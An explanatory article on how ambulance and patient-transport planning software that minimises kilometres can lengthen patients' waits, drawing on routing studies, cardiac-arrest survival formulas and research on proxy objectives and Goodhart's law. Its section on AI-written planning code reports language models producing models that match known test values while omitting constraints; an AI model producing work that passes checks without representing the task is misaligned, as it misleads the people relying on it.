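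The team tested the search on benchmark problems with up to 48 requests and four vehicles, for which the shortest possible total distance was already known. Across all the problems, the best of four runs was 0.18% above that minimum and the average run was 0.80% above it. On a day with 500 km of driving, those gaps are about 0.9 km and 4 km. Because the search gets this close to the minimum, a long wait in such a plan would probably result from the objective and the constraints, and rarely from a flaw in the search.

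Real schedules change during the day. *Recovery management for a dial-a-ride system with real-time disruptions*, by Paquay, Crama and Pironet, starts from the work of a non-profit organisation that drives patients to medical appointments and sometimes home again. A late consultation or a breakdown changes which vehicles are free and where, so the planner may have to reassign rides while the fleet is scattered across the region. An ambulance at +40 with an empty drive ahead of it then becomes a candidate for a patient at 0.

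### Distance against time on board

The closest academic work to the Belgian allegation comes from Hasselt University in Flanders. Molenbruch, Braekers and colleagues (2017) studied the conflict between a carrier's efficiency and the service its patients receive when planning shared rides. They used benchmark data rather than a Belgian carrier's records, so the study is evidence about planning methods and cannot confirm the allegation.

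Their program builds a set of plans rather than returning a single cheapest one. The plans differ in the vehicles' total distance and the patients' total ride time, and a plan stays in the set only if no other plan is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Economists and engineers call this a Pareto set. The search picks a plan from the set and tries to shorten its distance, then returns to the original plan and tries to shorten the rides. It adds any useful results to the set and removes the plans they beat. Users don't have to decide beforehand how many kilometres a minute of a patient's time is worth, but they do have to choose a plan at the end, when they can compare the distance and ride time of each.

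The 2017 study extended the benchmark problems with restrictions that are common in patient transport. Some patients cannot travel together, and some need a driver with particular qualifications. The team found a general pattern in how such restrictions affect a carrier's costs, which could help a carrier decide, for example, how many drivers to give medical training.

*Optimizing operational costs and service quality in dial-a-ride systems* (Molenbruch, 2017), a summary of a doctoral thesis, reports that plans costing slightly more than the minimum can be considerably better for passengers. The usual method returns only the cheapest plan that meets the minimum standards, so the carrier never sees a plan that would cost 1% more and be much more comfortable.

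Figures from a related problem give an idea of the size of the trade-off. *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for the Electric Autonomous Dial-A-Ride Problem* (2022) planned routes for electric self-driving vehicles, which also have to recharge. It solved a set of benchmark problems twice, first minimising only the fleet's total travel time, then giving three quarters of the weight to travel time and one quarter to excess ride time, the extra time passengers spend on board compared with a direct journey. The table shows how the second set of plans differed from the first.

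| Vehicles | Requests | Fleet travel time | Excess ride time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | +1.7% | −29% |
| 2 | 20 | +0.9% | −35% |
| 2 | 24 | +0.5% | −46% |
| 3 | 18 | +1.3% | −71% |
| 3 | 24 | +3.2% | −74% |
| 3 | 30 | +1.2% | −23% |
| 4 | 16 | +1.3% | −31% |

In the problem with three vehicles and 24 requests, for example, total travel time rose from 344.83 to 355.78 and excess ride time fell from 120.31 to 31.87. These plans are proven optimal, so the first set had the shortest possible travel time, but that small saving greatly increased passengers' excess ride time. The results support Molenbruch's finding about small cost increases, although they come from self-driving minibuses rather than ambulances and the percentages would be different for a Belgian carrier.

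When requests arrive during the day, considering passengers may not increase the vehicles' total travel time. *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning for Dynamic Electric Autonomous Dial-a-Ride Problem* (2026) compared three sets of weights. Moving a quarter of the weight from travel time to passengers' excess ride time reduced both. With half the weight on excess ride time, journeys became even more direct, but passengers shared fewer rides and total travel time rose. Giving travel time less weight can reduce it because the program plans without knowing later requests, so the plan that looks shortest at first may turn out to be longer. With perfect knowledge of the day, a program could not reduce travel time by aiming at something else.

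Ride time does not include a patient's wait for the ambulance, because it starts when she gets in. *The Bi-objective Electric Autonomous Dial-a-Ride Problem* (2025) likewise suggests measuring inconvenience by the length of a passenger's detour. Patients on stretchers who travel one at a time make no detours for other passengers, so every plan gives them the same direct ride. Because total ride time is then the same in every plan, adding it to the objective has no effect, and the program still chooses by kilometres alone.

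The Hasselt researchers were aware of part of this problem. Molenbruch describes extending the scheduling method so that it does not turn excess time on board into unnecessary waiting. In their 2015 paper, Molenbruch and colleagues named waiting time as a possible further objective and cited surveys in which passengers' concerns differed from what the planning methods took into account.

Carriers can also protect patients with tighter time windows. Molenbruch, Braekers and Caris (2017), in *Operational Effects of Service Level Variations for the Dial-a-Ride Problem*, calculated operating costs for 78 combinations of limits on how far a pickup or drop-off could be from the preferred time and how much longer than a direct journey the ride could take. Stricter limits raise costs because they leave fewer ways to combine passengers in one vehicle. A carrier that has won a contract on price therefore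 has a reason to ask for wide windows, which allow the 40-minute wait.

### Minimising the number of vehicles

Planners can also minimise operating costs other than kilometres. Armbrust, Pachatz and colleagues (2021) worked with two transport providers in rural Austria and tested separate scenarios for minimising kilometres, the number of vehicles in use and the number of requests left without a ride. Leaving a vehicle at its base all day may save the operator the cost of a crew as well as fuel, so using fewer vehicles can save more money than driving fewer kilometres.

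Planning software in Lombardy, in northern Italy, has an objective of this kind. *Artificial intelligence handbook* (2026), a blog post by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), describes its use in the region's ambulance transport control room. The software computes the minimum number of vehicles of each type needed for a list of planned journeys and learns from the schedule every day. EENA reports that it optimises patients' transport time and frees ambulances sooner for other journeys or emergency shifts. The post gives no figures for these effects and does not mention a limit on how long patients may wait for a ride.

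Minimising the number of vehicles can select a distant ambulance even when minimising kilometres would not. If the far ambulance in the straight-road example has its base at +40, sending it to the patient adds 80 km, against 30 km for the near one, so a program that minimised kilometres would choose the near ambulance. But if the far ambulance is already working that day and the near one is not, using the near one raises the number of vehicles from one to two, so a program that counts only vehicles sends the far one.

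Suppose three patients at a dialysis centre finish treatment at noon. Each lives 20 minutes away in a different direction, and none can share an ambulance. With three ambulances at the centre, all three patients leave at noon. With one, the first patient leaves at noon, the second waits until 12.40 and the third until 1.20. If the ambulances all start and end at the centre, the total distance is the same in both plans, so minimising kilometres would not favour either. A program that minimised the number of vehicles would use one ambulance, provided the time windows allowed a wait of an hour and 20 minutes.

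Dialysis patients in Lombardy have had waits like that. VareseNews (2017), a local news site, reported that the region had more than 7,500 dialysis patients. After four hours of treatment, they generally waited over an hour to start the journey home, and waits of more than an hour and a half were very common. The article criticised the carriers for lateness, unsuitable vehicles and untrained drivers, but did not attribute the delays to software. Nothing connects those waits to the planner that EENA described nine years later, and the planner may have shortened them. If it frees an ambulance for emergency shifts, it could also help patients who are much more seriously ill. Whether dialysis patients gain or lose depends on how long the planner allows them to wait, and on whether the control room keeps the spare vehicles close enough to use when a treatment finishes late.

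## What longer waits do to patients

The harm from waiting longer for a distant ambulance depends mainly on the patient's condition. Eight extra minutes can take away most of a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival. Someone with a broken leg spends eight more minutes in pain, and someone going home from dialysis gets there slightly later.

### Cardiac arrest

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and brain damage begins within minutes. Chest compressions (CPR) keep some blood moving, and a defibrillator can shock some hearts back into a working rhythm, but both are less likely to succeed the later they start. Medical researchers describe this decline with a survival function, a formula that gives the probability of survival for a given delay before treatment.

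Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*, compared four such formulas. Larsen and colleagues based theirs on patients in King County, in the US state of Washington, who had ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that a shock can correct:

survival = 0.67 − 0.023 × (minutes to CPR) − 0.011 × (minutes to defibrillation) − 0.021 × (minutes to advanced life support)

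All three delays run from the patient's collapse. Advanced life support includes treatments such as drugs and a breathing tube. If a patient received all three treatments immediately on collapse, the chance of survival would be 67%. Each minute without any treatment lowers that chance by 5.5 percentage points, because all three delays grow. If a bystander is already doing CPR, each further minute before the ambulance brings the other two treatments lowers the chance by 3.2 points. Because the formula is a straight line, it eventually gives a probability below zero, which is impossible. Where it predicted that nobody would survive, between 3% and 20% of patients did.

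De Maio and colleagues used records from Ontario, in Canada, and fitted a curve that flattens out instead:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.679 + 0.262t))

Here t is the response time in minutes. For a response of 4 minutes, the exponent is 1.727 and the chance of survival is about 15%. For 12 minutes, the exponent is 3.823 and the chance is about 2%. The critical patient in the earlier example would wait 4 minutes for the ambulance 4 km away or 12 minutes for the one 12 km away. Among 100 such patients, about 13 more would die if the dispatcher sent the distant ambulance instead of the near one.

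That calculation includes only the drive in the response time. Erkut and colleagues measure response time from the call, and in one simulation they allowed an average of 3 minutes before the vehicle set off. Adding those 3 minutes gives response times of 7 and 15 minutes, with survival chances of 7.5% and 1%. Sending the distant ambulance would still remove most of the patient's chance of survival, but the loss would be about 6.5 percentage points instead of 13.

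To put the four formulas on the same footing, Erkut and colleagues assumed that someone calls as soon as the patient collapses and that nobody does CPR before the crew arrives. The crew gives a shock one minute after arriving, and the patient gets advanced life support in hospital 16 minutes after the crew's arrival. The formulas then give these chances of survival:

| Source of the data | Patients | 4-minute response | 12-minute response |
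|---|---|---|---|
| King County (Larsen and colleagues) | Ventricular fibrillation only | 10% | 0% |
| Tucson and King County | Ventricular fibrillation only | 30% | 6% |
| Amsterdam and surroundings | All arrests that crews treated | 22% | 3% |
| Ontario (De Maio and colleagues) | All arrests that crews treated | 15% | 2% |

The formulas' estimates of the chance of survival with a 4-minute response differ by a factor of three, but in all of them most of that chance is gone by 12 minutes. None describes Belgium, where a critical call brings an emergency doctor and a nurse as well as an ambulance. Bystanders also make a large difference. In the Tucson and King County formula, CPR started after one minute raises the chance of survival with a 12-minute response from 6% to 16%, although its developers found the formula too optimistic about long delays.

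De Maio and colleagues' full model also included the patient's age, whether anyone saw the collapse and whether a bystander, firefighter or police officer gave CPR. They averaged over these factors with an ad hoc procedure to get the shorter Ontario formula, so it fits only populations like Ontario's. Survival here means leaving hospital alive, with or without brain damage. Because the data contain only cardiac arrests, the formula can't help a dispatcher choose between a stroke and a fall.

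One study examined cardiac arrests in casinos, where security cameras recorded when patients collapsed and trained security officers gave CPR and shocks. Most researchers have to rely on a bystander's guess about the time of collapse or leave it out. Of the patients who received a shock within 3 minutes of collapsing, 74% survived, against 49% of those who received it later. Erkut and colleagues considered this perhaps the most convincing evidence that speed saves lives in cardiac arrest.

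Holmén, Herlitz and colleagues (2020) used Sweden's large registry of cardiac arrests in *Shortening Ambulance Response Time Increases Survival in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. According to *Spotlight on Research*, a digest in a journal for paramedics, they analysed more than 20,000 arrests from 2008 to 2017 in four groups, with response times of 0–6, 7–9, 10–15 and more than 15 minutes. After they adjusted for age, sex, year and place of collapse, 30-day survival fell as response time rose. Yet over 30 years, Swedish response times for cardiac arrest had doubled while survival had risen substantially. Other improvements must have more than made up for the slower ambulances, so the national trend alone would be a misleading guide to the effect of delay.

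The registry's times are not exact either. In *Quantifying discrepancies between EMS time intervals in the Swedish Registry*, Boberg, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) compared 56,969 records with the dispatch centres' automatic logs. At national level, the time from a vehicle's dispatch to its arrival matched almost perfectly. But the time from the emergency call to arrival was typically 81 seconds shorter in the registry, where most crews enter the times by hand, sometimes days later. This gap narrowed from 133 seconds in 2015 to 67 in 2024, so registry response times would have grown by about a minute even if ambulances had been no slower. An error of this size could put some patients in the wrong group in Holmén and colleagues' study, but it probably does not explain the whole decline in survival.

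Estimates of how much one minute matters vary widely. Sund (2013), in *Developing an analytical tool for evaluating EMS system design changes*, combined simulated driving times in Stockholm with registry data on survival. Ambulances that arrived a minute sooner raised predicted survival from 3.9% to 4.6%, or seven more survivors in every 1,000 cardiac arrests. In Taipei, *Influence of advanced life support response time* covered 4,278 adults and found that each minute's delay reduced the chance of survival by 7% and the chance of surviving in good neurological condition by 9%. At the Taipei rate, an eight-minute delay would leave a patient with 56% of the original chance of survival. Under the Ontario formula, a delay from minute 4 to minute 12 would leave 14%. The Taipei researchers measured the wait for a crew that could give advanced life support, and some patients may have had simpler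 help before that.

A nearby defibrillator can matter more than an ambulance arriving several minutes sooner. Danish researchers studied 7,471 cardiac arrests that a bystander saw and treated with CPR, all with ambulance response times of 25 minutes or less. HealthDay, a health news service, reported that 44.5% of the patients who also got a shock from a bystander were alive after 30 days, more than twice the share among the rest. Some of that difference may come from differences between the patients, since a defibrillator works only on certain heart rhythms.

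### Injuries, strokes and other emergencies

Severely injured patients as a group lose their chance of survival more slowly than patients in cardiac arrest, although heavy bleeding can kill in minutes. *Prehospital times and outcomes for hypotensive trauma patients in Sweden* (Limbäck, Lapidus and Bäckström, 2026) covers 3,740 injured people with very low blood pressure, often a sign of serious blood loss, of whom 24.5% died within 30 days. After adjustment for age, sex, the type and severity of injury, and vital signs, every ten extra minutes before hospital was associated with a 5.1% rise in the odds of death (the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving). For a patient at average risk, eight extra minutes would raise the probability of death from 24.5% to about 25.2%.

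That estimate is uncertain, as its confidence interval runs from no effect to almost double the stated effect. It also covers the whole time before hospital, not only the wait for the crew. The median response time, from dispatch to arrival, was 11 minutes, and crews spent a median of 20 minutes at the scene. Part of that time went on treatment that may have helped, so a minute with no crew present could do more harm than a minute of treatment.

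American research on road crashes suggests a much larger effect. James Byrne and colleagues compared 2,268 US counties using more than 2.2 million ambulance responses, according to HealthDay (2019). They adjusted for rurality, time at the scene, transport time, access to trauma care and traffic safety laws. The odds of death were 46% higher with a 12-minute response than with a 7-minute one, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Even Brief EMS Delay Can Cost Lives After Car Crash*. But the study compared counties, and a county with slow ambulances may also have faster roads or older cars. The adjustments can't remove every such difference.

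*Influence of on-scene time and prehospital interventions on inhospital mortality*, a study of 13,533 injured patients in Taiwan, found no significant difference in response time between those who died in hospital and those who survived. The patients who died had spent longer at the scene, 11.4 minutes against 9.64, but they also had worse injuries and needed more treatment there.

When a clot causes a stroke, brain cells keep dying until doctors restore the blood flow, which they can do only in hospital and after a scan. The wait for the ambulance is one part of the delay, along with the time before anyone calls, the drive to hospital and the time in the emergency department. Many stroke patients survive with a disability, so a study that counts only deaths would miss much of the harm. In 2004 the ambulance service in Calgary, Canada, put 1,395 stroke calls in its second priority class.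 Erkut and colleagues list these among the calls for which a faster response is better, but they give no survival function for stroke. Nearly all the research they found on response time and survival concerned cardiac arrest.

*Prehospital time and mortality in patients* (Mills, 2019) cites studies that found higher mortality with longer drives to hospital after heart attacks, accidental injuries and breathing emergencies. However, a British randomised study of patients with suspected brain injuries found no difference in 30-day mortality when ambulances drove past the nearest hospital to a specialist centre less than an hour away. This doesn't show that the same patients could safely wait longer for an ambulance, because they would have no crew with them during the wait and the delay wouldn't get them better care.

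Many falls are less urgent, but about a third of people aged 65 and over fall each year, and some cannot get up. *Ambulance response times and mortality in elderly fallers* cites earlier research that linked a long time on the floor with serious injuries, hospital admission and death. The link may arise partly because frail people are both less able to get up and more likely to die. Even so, the word "fall" on a dispatcher's screen understates the harm that an hour on a cold floor does to an 85-year-old.

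### Why raw comparisons mislead

*Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival* (Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 studies with 691,056 patients and concluded that there was too little evidence to infer an association between response time and survival. The pooled odds ratio, where 1 means no association, was 1.02 for cardiac arrest (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.21) and 1.21 for trauma (0.80 to 1.84).

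This is weak evidence that speed makes no difference. Results from the 27 cardiac arrest studies behind the pooled figure varied far more than chance could explain. Some studies in the review estimated the effect of each minute while others compared fast responses with slow ones, and an average of the two is hard to interpret. All but two of the 115 studies were observational, and Hansen and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence very low.

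They also warn of confounding by indication, which here means that sicker patients get faster ambulances. Suppose a service has 1,000 critical patients and 1,000 with minor problems. Critical patients have a 30% risk of death if a crew reaches them within 8 minutes and a 40% risk if it arrives later. Patients with minor problems have a 1% risk either way. Dispatchers get crews to 90% of the critical patients within 8 minutes, but to only 30% of the others.

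| | Help within 8 minutes | Help later |
|---|---|---|
| Critical patients | 270 of 900 die (30%) | 40 of 100 die (40%) |
| Minor patients | 3 of 300 die (1%) | 7 of 700 die (1%) |
| All patients | 273 of 1,200 die (23%) | 47 of 800 die (6%) |

In the bottom row, patients with a fast ambulance are almost four times as likely to die as those with a slow one, even though speed helps the critical patients and harms nobody. An operator that checked its software this way could conclude that its delays were harmless.

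Researchers can adjust for severity, but only as far as someone has recorded it. A dispatcher who hears panic in a caller's voice may hurry the crew, and the panic won't be in the data. This problem affects studies of cardiac arrest less because nearly every recognised case gets the highest priority. That may be one reason why the survival curves for cardiac arrest are much clearer than the evidence for other conditions.

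Wilde (2013), in *Do Emergency Medical System Response Times Matter for Health Outcomes?*, used emergency calls in Utah to separate the effect of response time from that of dispatchers' judgement of each case. An ambulance usually takes longer to reach a place far from the nearest ambulance agency's headquarters, but the location of the headquarters does not affect how ill a patient is when the call is made. Wilde therefore used distance as what economists call an instrument, comparing patients only by the part of the response time that distance predicts. Measured this way, response time had a significant effect on mortality and on the chance of hospital admission, but not on the treatment patients received in hospital.

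A weakness of the method is that people who live far from an ambulance base may also be older or live further from a hospital, and either could raise mortality regardless of the ambulance's response time. But the method fits the Belgian allegation more closely than most of this research does. A program that sends a distant vehicle to save money causes a delay unrelated to how ill the patient is, and Wilde tried to isolate the effect of that kind of delay.

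*It Could Be Worse...It Could Be Raining* used rain for the same purpose, since it slows ambulances regardless of the patient's condition. An extra minute raised the probability of death by 0.7 percentage points and the probability of a severe cardiovascular condition by 1.6 points. The test is fair only if rain affects patients solely by slowing the ambulance. That is doubtful for road accidents, because rain causes some of them, but more plausible for heart attacks.

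### How many calls are time-critical

For most emergency calls, a few minutes probably make no difference to survival. According to *Ambulancezorg, van spoedzorgorganisatie naar mobiele zorgverlener* (2024), a paper from the Dutch ambulance services' association AZN, time is decisive in 5% of urgent runs, those for patients who need resuscitation, are choking or are bleeding to death. Dutch ambulances make more than 700,000 urgent runs a year, so this is about 35,000 runs, or roughly 2.5% of the 1.4 million total. The Dutch services have introduced a top category, A0, to put these patients ahead of all other urgent calls.

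In the same paper, AZN criticises the Dutch target of reaching urgent patients within 15 minutes, a figure Belgium also uses. It traces the target to planning in the 1970s and argues that it has no medical basis, because 15 minutes is far too long for a patient who needs resuscitation, while a patient with a broken leg comes to no harm if the ambulance takes 17. The association has an interest in criticising the target, since outsiders often judge its members by it. But its medical point agrees with the survival functions, which give a patient in cardiac arrest little chance of survival after 15 minutes.

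American estimates are similar. In *When Do Minutes Matter?*, ESO, a company that sells software to ambulance services, reports research with Johns Hopkins University on 1.7 million incidents, 6% of which involved a time-critical intervention. *Rethinking Emergency Medical Services*, from NAEMT, an association of ambulance staff, estimates that 6.9% of patients need a potentially lifesaving intervention. As part of a case for changing how services use their scarce staff, it argues that response times have little or no effect on most patients.

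Erkut and colleagues counted differently and got a far larger share. Of Calgary's 14,152 top-priority calls in 2004, 17.4% were for chest pain, cardiac arrest or other heart problems. Adding the ten next most common categories, such as breathing problems, traffic accidents and seizures, brought the total to almost 80%. They thought it safe to argue that response time matters in all these categories, but they did not measure its effect. Many people who call about chest pain do not need urgent treatment, so the 80% includes many patients for whom speed would have made no difference. But the Dutch 5% leaves out strokes and most heart attacks, where delay can do harm more gradually.

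A study of all patients can easily miss a large effect on a few of them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 urgent calls are time-critical, and that every response takes 12 minutes instead of 4. If the Ontario formula held for all 50 patients, six or seven more of them would die. Across the 1,000 calls, that is an increase of 0.65 percentage points, which would be hard to detect among deaths from other causes. The rain study's estimate of 0.7 points for a single minute of delay is about nine times the per-minute increase in this example. Its patients may have been much sicker than average, delay may also harm many people outside the time-critical 5%, or the estimate may be too high.

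Dispatchers also cannot always tell which calls belong to the 5%. In Calgary, the second priority class included 3,961 calls about chest pain and 3,570 about breathing problems. Erkut and colleagues point out that some of these may have been misclassified top-priority cases, and that other patients may have become critical while they waited. A rule that sends distant ambulances only to "stable" patients would therefore still delay help for some who are in danger.

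### Planned journeys

A late planned ride rarely threatens a life, and a survival function would not measure how it harms the patient. The Observatoire des maladies chroniques describes patient transport as a way to prevent missed doctor's appointments and free hospital beds sooner when patients are ready to leave, but it gives no figures for either. Most of its evidence on waiting is testimony, such as that of a parent from Antwerp whose family got home from hospital at nine or ten at night. These accounts illustrate what long waits are like but can't establish how many patients experience them.

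Some patients in planned transport are quite ill. An ambulance worker told the Observatoire that people travel lying down because, for example, they feel too sick to walk after chemotherapy or their blood sugar is too low. Others are in severe pain or have a sudden flare-up of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. A nurse can look after them while they wait for the ambulance in hospital, but at home there may be nobody to notice if they get worse.

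Small delays also add up for people who travel often. Patients recovering from Covid-19 visited one hospital's lung rehabilitation service two or three times a week for three to six months, and another patient went to hospital three times a week for a chronic illness. In the straight-road example, the cheaper plan made the patient wait 35 minutes longer. That delay on each journey home, three times a week, would add up to 91 hours a year. A dialysis patient who regularly waited over an hour, as many in Lombardy did in 2017, would lose more than 150 hours a year.

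Patients who arrive late at hospital can lose some of their treatment. A dialysis centre may have to shorten their session because the next patient needs the machine, and a clinic may give their appointment to somebody else. For some patients, a missed appointment means another long journey. A person in Libramont who needs an insulin pump, for example, has to fetch it from Arlon or Namur, and only during working hours. In a 2020 survey by the Flemish patients' platform, Vlaams Patiëntenplatform, respondents travelled between 5 and 266 km for their care. The Observatoire's testimonies about cancelled appointments are weak evidence that late vehicles often make people miss treatment, because they mostly concern cost.

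Late rides home can also affect emergency patients. Someone who is ready to leave at noon but waits until four for an ambulance may occupy a bed for those four hours. If the hospital is full, a patient who needs that bed has to stay in the emergency department, and the next ambulance crew may have to wait to hand over its patient. While it waits, it can't answer another 112 call. How often this happens in Belgium depends on how full the hospitals are and on whether they have a lounge where patients can wait after giving up their beds. A carrier's planning program would not count any of this, because these delays affect the hospital and patients who never booked a ride.

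## Why optimising a proxy can harm the people it should serve

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the goal that matters. Kilometres are a rough proxy for a carrier's costs and a much worse one for how well it looks after its patients. Driving fewer kilometres often helps patients too, since a short drive to the patient saves both fuel and time. But a program that searches for the fewest kilometres will also find plans that shorten the driving by making patients' care worse.

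### Three faults in an objective

An objective function can fail patients by leaving out their waiting time, measuring it badly, or giving it too little weight. Any of these faults can lead a dispatch system to send a patient the same distant ambulance, but each needs a different correction.

A program that minimises only kilometres does not minimise waiting time, even if its constraints limit it. The same fault can occur elsewhere in health care. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of medical systems that learn from rewards, warns that rewarding early discharge can put patients' safety at risk.

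Measuring patients' interests badly is harder to notice than leaving them out, because the objective appears to include the patient. A carrier might add a penalty for late pickups but count lateness only from the end of the time window, so a 55-minute wait inside a one-hour window would count as no wait. Average response time has a similar flaw in emergencies, because it gives a minute the same weight for a broken leg as for a cardiac arrest. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) instead lets the measure vary with the type of emergency and with the crew and equipment sent.

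A program that gives too little weight to patients' waiting time can make the same choice as one that leaves it out. In the straight-road example, sending the far ambulance saved 10 km but made the patient wait 35 minutes longer. If the program counted each minute of waiting as 0.2 km, those 35 minutes would count as only 7 km, and it would still send the far ambulance. It would switch to the near one at about 0.29 km per minute. But even a small weight limits the harm. At 0.2 km per minute, saving 10 km could justify at most 50 extra minutes of waiting, whereas with no weight on waiting it could justify any delay that the constraints allowed.

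A designer can also leave something out by accident, and using AI to write the software creates new ways for this to happen. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that turn a written description of a planning problem into a mathematical model and code. Developers often test such code by checking that it finds the known best value for an example. Specialists labelled 6,292 of these AI-written answers, and for some language models, up to 31.1% of the answers with the right value still misrepresented the problem. This can happen when the code omits a constraint that makes no difference in the example. If the code leaves out a carrier's 30-minute limit on waiting, for instance, a test on a quiet day when nobody would wait that long would still give the right total.

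A carrier may deliberately leave waiting time out of its program's objective because nobody pays it to be quick. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it cannot fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying an AI system's objective as a closely related problem. Planned transport has both problems, because an insurance fund has to get what it wants from a carrier and the carrier has to get what it wants from a program. A program that does exactly what the carrier wants could still serve the fund's members badly.

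### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The clearest theoretical account of omission comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, which they call attributes. A machine changes the world on the person's behalf, but its objective mentions only J of those attributes, where J is smaller than L. The model makes four main assumptions:

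- The person's welfare, U, rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state of the world, s, is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The machine keeps improving its score until it reaches the best possible one, or gets as close as it can.

If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective leaves out ends up at its floor. The proof is short:

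1. Suppose the machine has settled on a state in which some omitted attribute is still above its floor.
2. Lowering that attribute slightly lowers C, which frees some resources.
3. The machine can use those resources to raise an attribute that the objective does mention.
4. The score goes up, because the objective counts the gain and ignores the loss.
5. The original state therefore did not have the best score, so the machine would not have settled on it.

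The argument depends on the omitted attribute using resources that could instead raise the machine's score. If lowering the attribute freed no such resources, the score would not change, and optimising it would not favour lowering the attribute. The machine can harm people without any preference for doing so, as long as what they lose can be used to raise its score.

This result alone does not prove that the person ends up worse off, because the floor might be comfortable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact (closed and bounded) for every level of welfare u. Diminishing returns, where each further gain in a favoured attribute adds less welfare or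 uses more resources, are a typical reason for this condition to hold. Second, the floor of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, so that welfare is 16, and the site's objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the program raises those two, welfare can climb to 20, with all four attributes at 5, and somebody who checked the site at that point would conclude that the objective was working well. But the program scores highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are both 0, if zero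 is the floor, and welfare is then only 14.1.

An incomplete objective can also help, under conditions that a third theorem sets out. The objective has to mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the welfare gained per unit of shared resource:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The machine must also waste nothing, and the changes must be small. Under these conditions, any rise in the score also raises welfare. Larger changes can alter which attributes are most sensitive, and then a higher score no longer guarantees higher welfare.

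### Do ambulance fleets meet the assumptions?

Ambulance rides share resources, since each ride uses vehicles and crew hours that another could have used. If patients wait longer, the carrier has more ways to combine journeys and avoid empty drives. But once the rides are in the cheapest order, another ten minutes of waiting may not save any distance, and sometimes the nearest ambulance is also the cheapest. The theorem assumes that every small loss frees something useful, whereas ambulance assignments change in jumps. The prediction for a fleet is therefore weaker. The program may make any patient wait until the end of the time window to save one kilometre, but it will not make every patient wait that long.

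The assumptions of thorough optimisation and diminishing returns both fit reasonably well. Good scheduling heuristics come within about 1% of the shortest possible distance, and in the study of self-driving minibuses, saving the last few per cent of travel time added greatly to passengers' detours.

The worst possible outcome depends on the patient. For a planned ride, a one-hour time window limits the wait to an hour, and a carrier cannot save more kilometres than it drives, so the unlimited damage of the second theorem cannot happen. For a patient in cardiac arrest, the wait has no such limit unless the designers add one, and the worst outcome is death. An objective that causes tolerable delays in planned transport could therefore be lethal if a carrier used the same program for emergencies.

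In delivery planning, a score can improve while some people fall behind. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) modelled how to choose a vehicle's route and share out its supplies. As capacity rose from very scarce to about half of average demand, the objective value increased, but so did the disparities in allocation. A manager who watched only the objective value would have missed this. Even so, optimising the route and the allocation together was considerably fairer than using the simpler rules in the study.

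### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart studied the British government's attempts to control inflation through money supply targets. He concluded that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually put it more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways in which optimising a proxy can go wrong. The "extremal" variant applies most directly to a program that minimises kilometres. In this variant, a relationship that holds under ordinary conditions can fail when someone pushes the measure to an extreme. A carrier's old records might show that patients waited less on days when the fleet drove less, because dispatchers who usually send the closest ambulance keep both figures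 low. But a program that minimises driving will consider plans those dispatchers never tried, and the records contain no evidence about how long patients would wait under those plans.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the risks of advanced AI, notes that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal does not mean that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal. It also notes that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make things worse. A carrier therefore has to test its measure on the plans that the program chooses.

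The harm from optimising a proxy depends partly on how far the proxy can diverge from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the proxy too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal, and that the law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, meaning that very large gaps are not so rare. Emergency calls look like a long-tailed case, because a delay that hardly matters to most patients can kill a few.

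### Health spending as a measure of need

A proxy can also fail when nobody pushes it to an extreme or cheats. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

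The team had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

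The software predicted cost well. Patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 if they were Black and $4,995 if they were White. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination, and a lack of trust in doctors. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the designers had ignored an additional cause, because spending depends on access to care as well as on illness.

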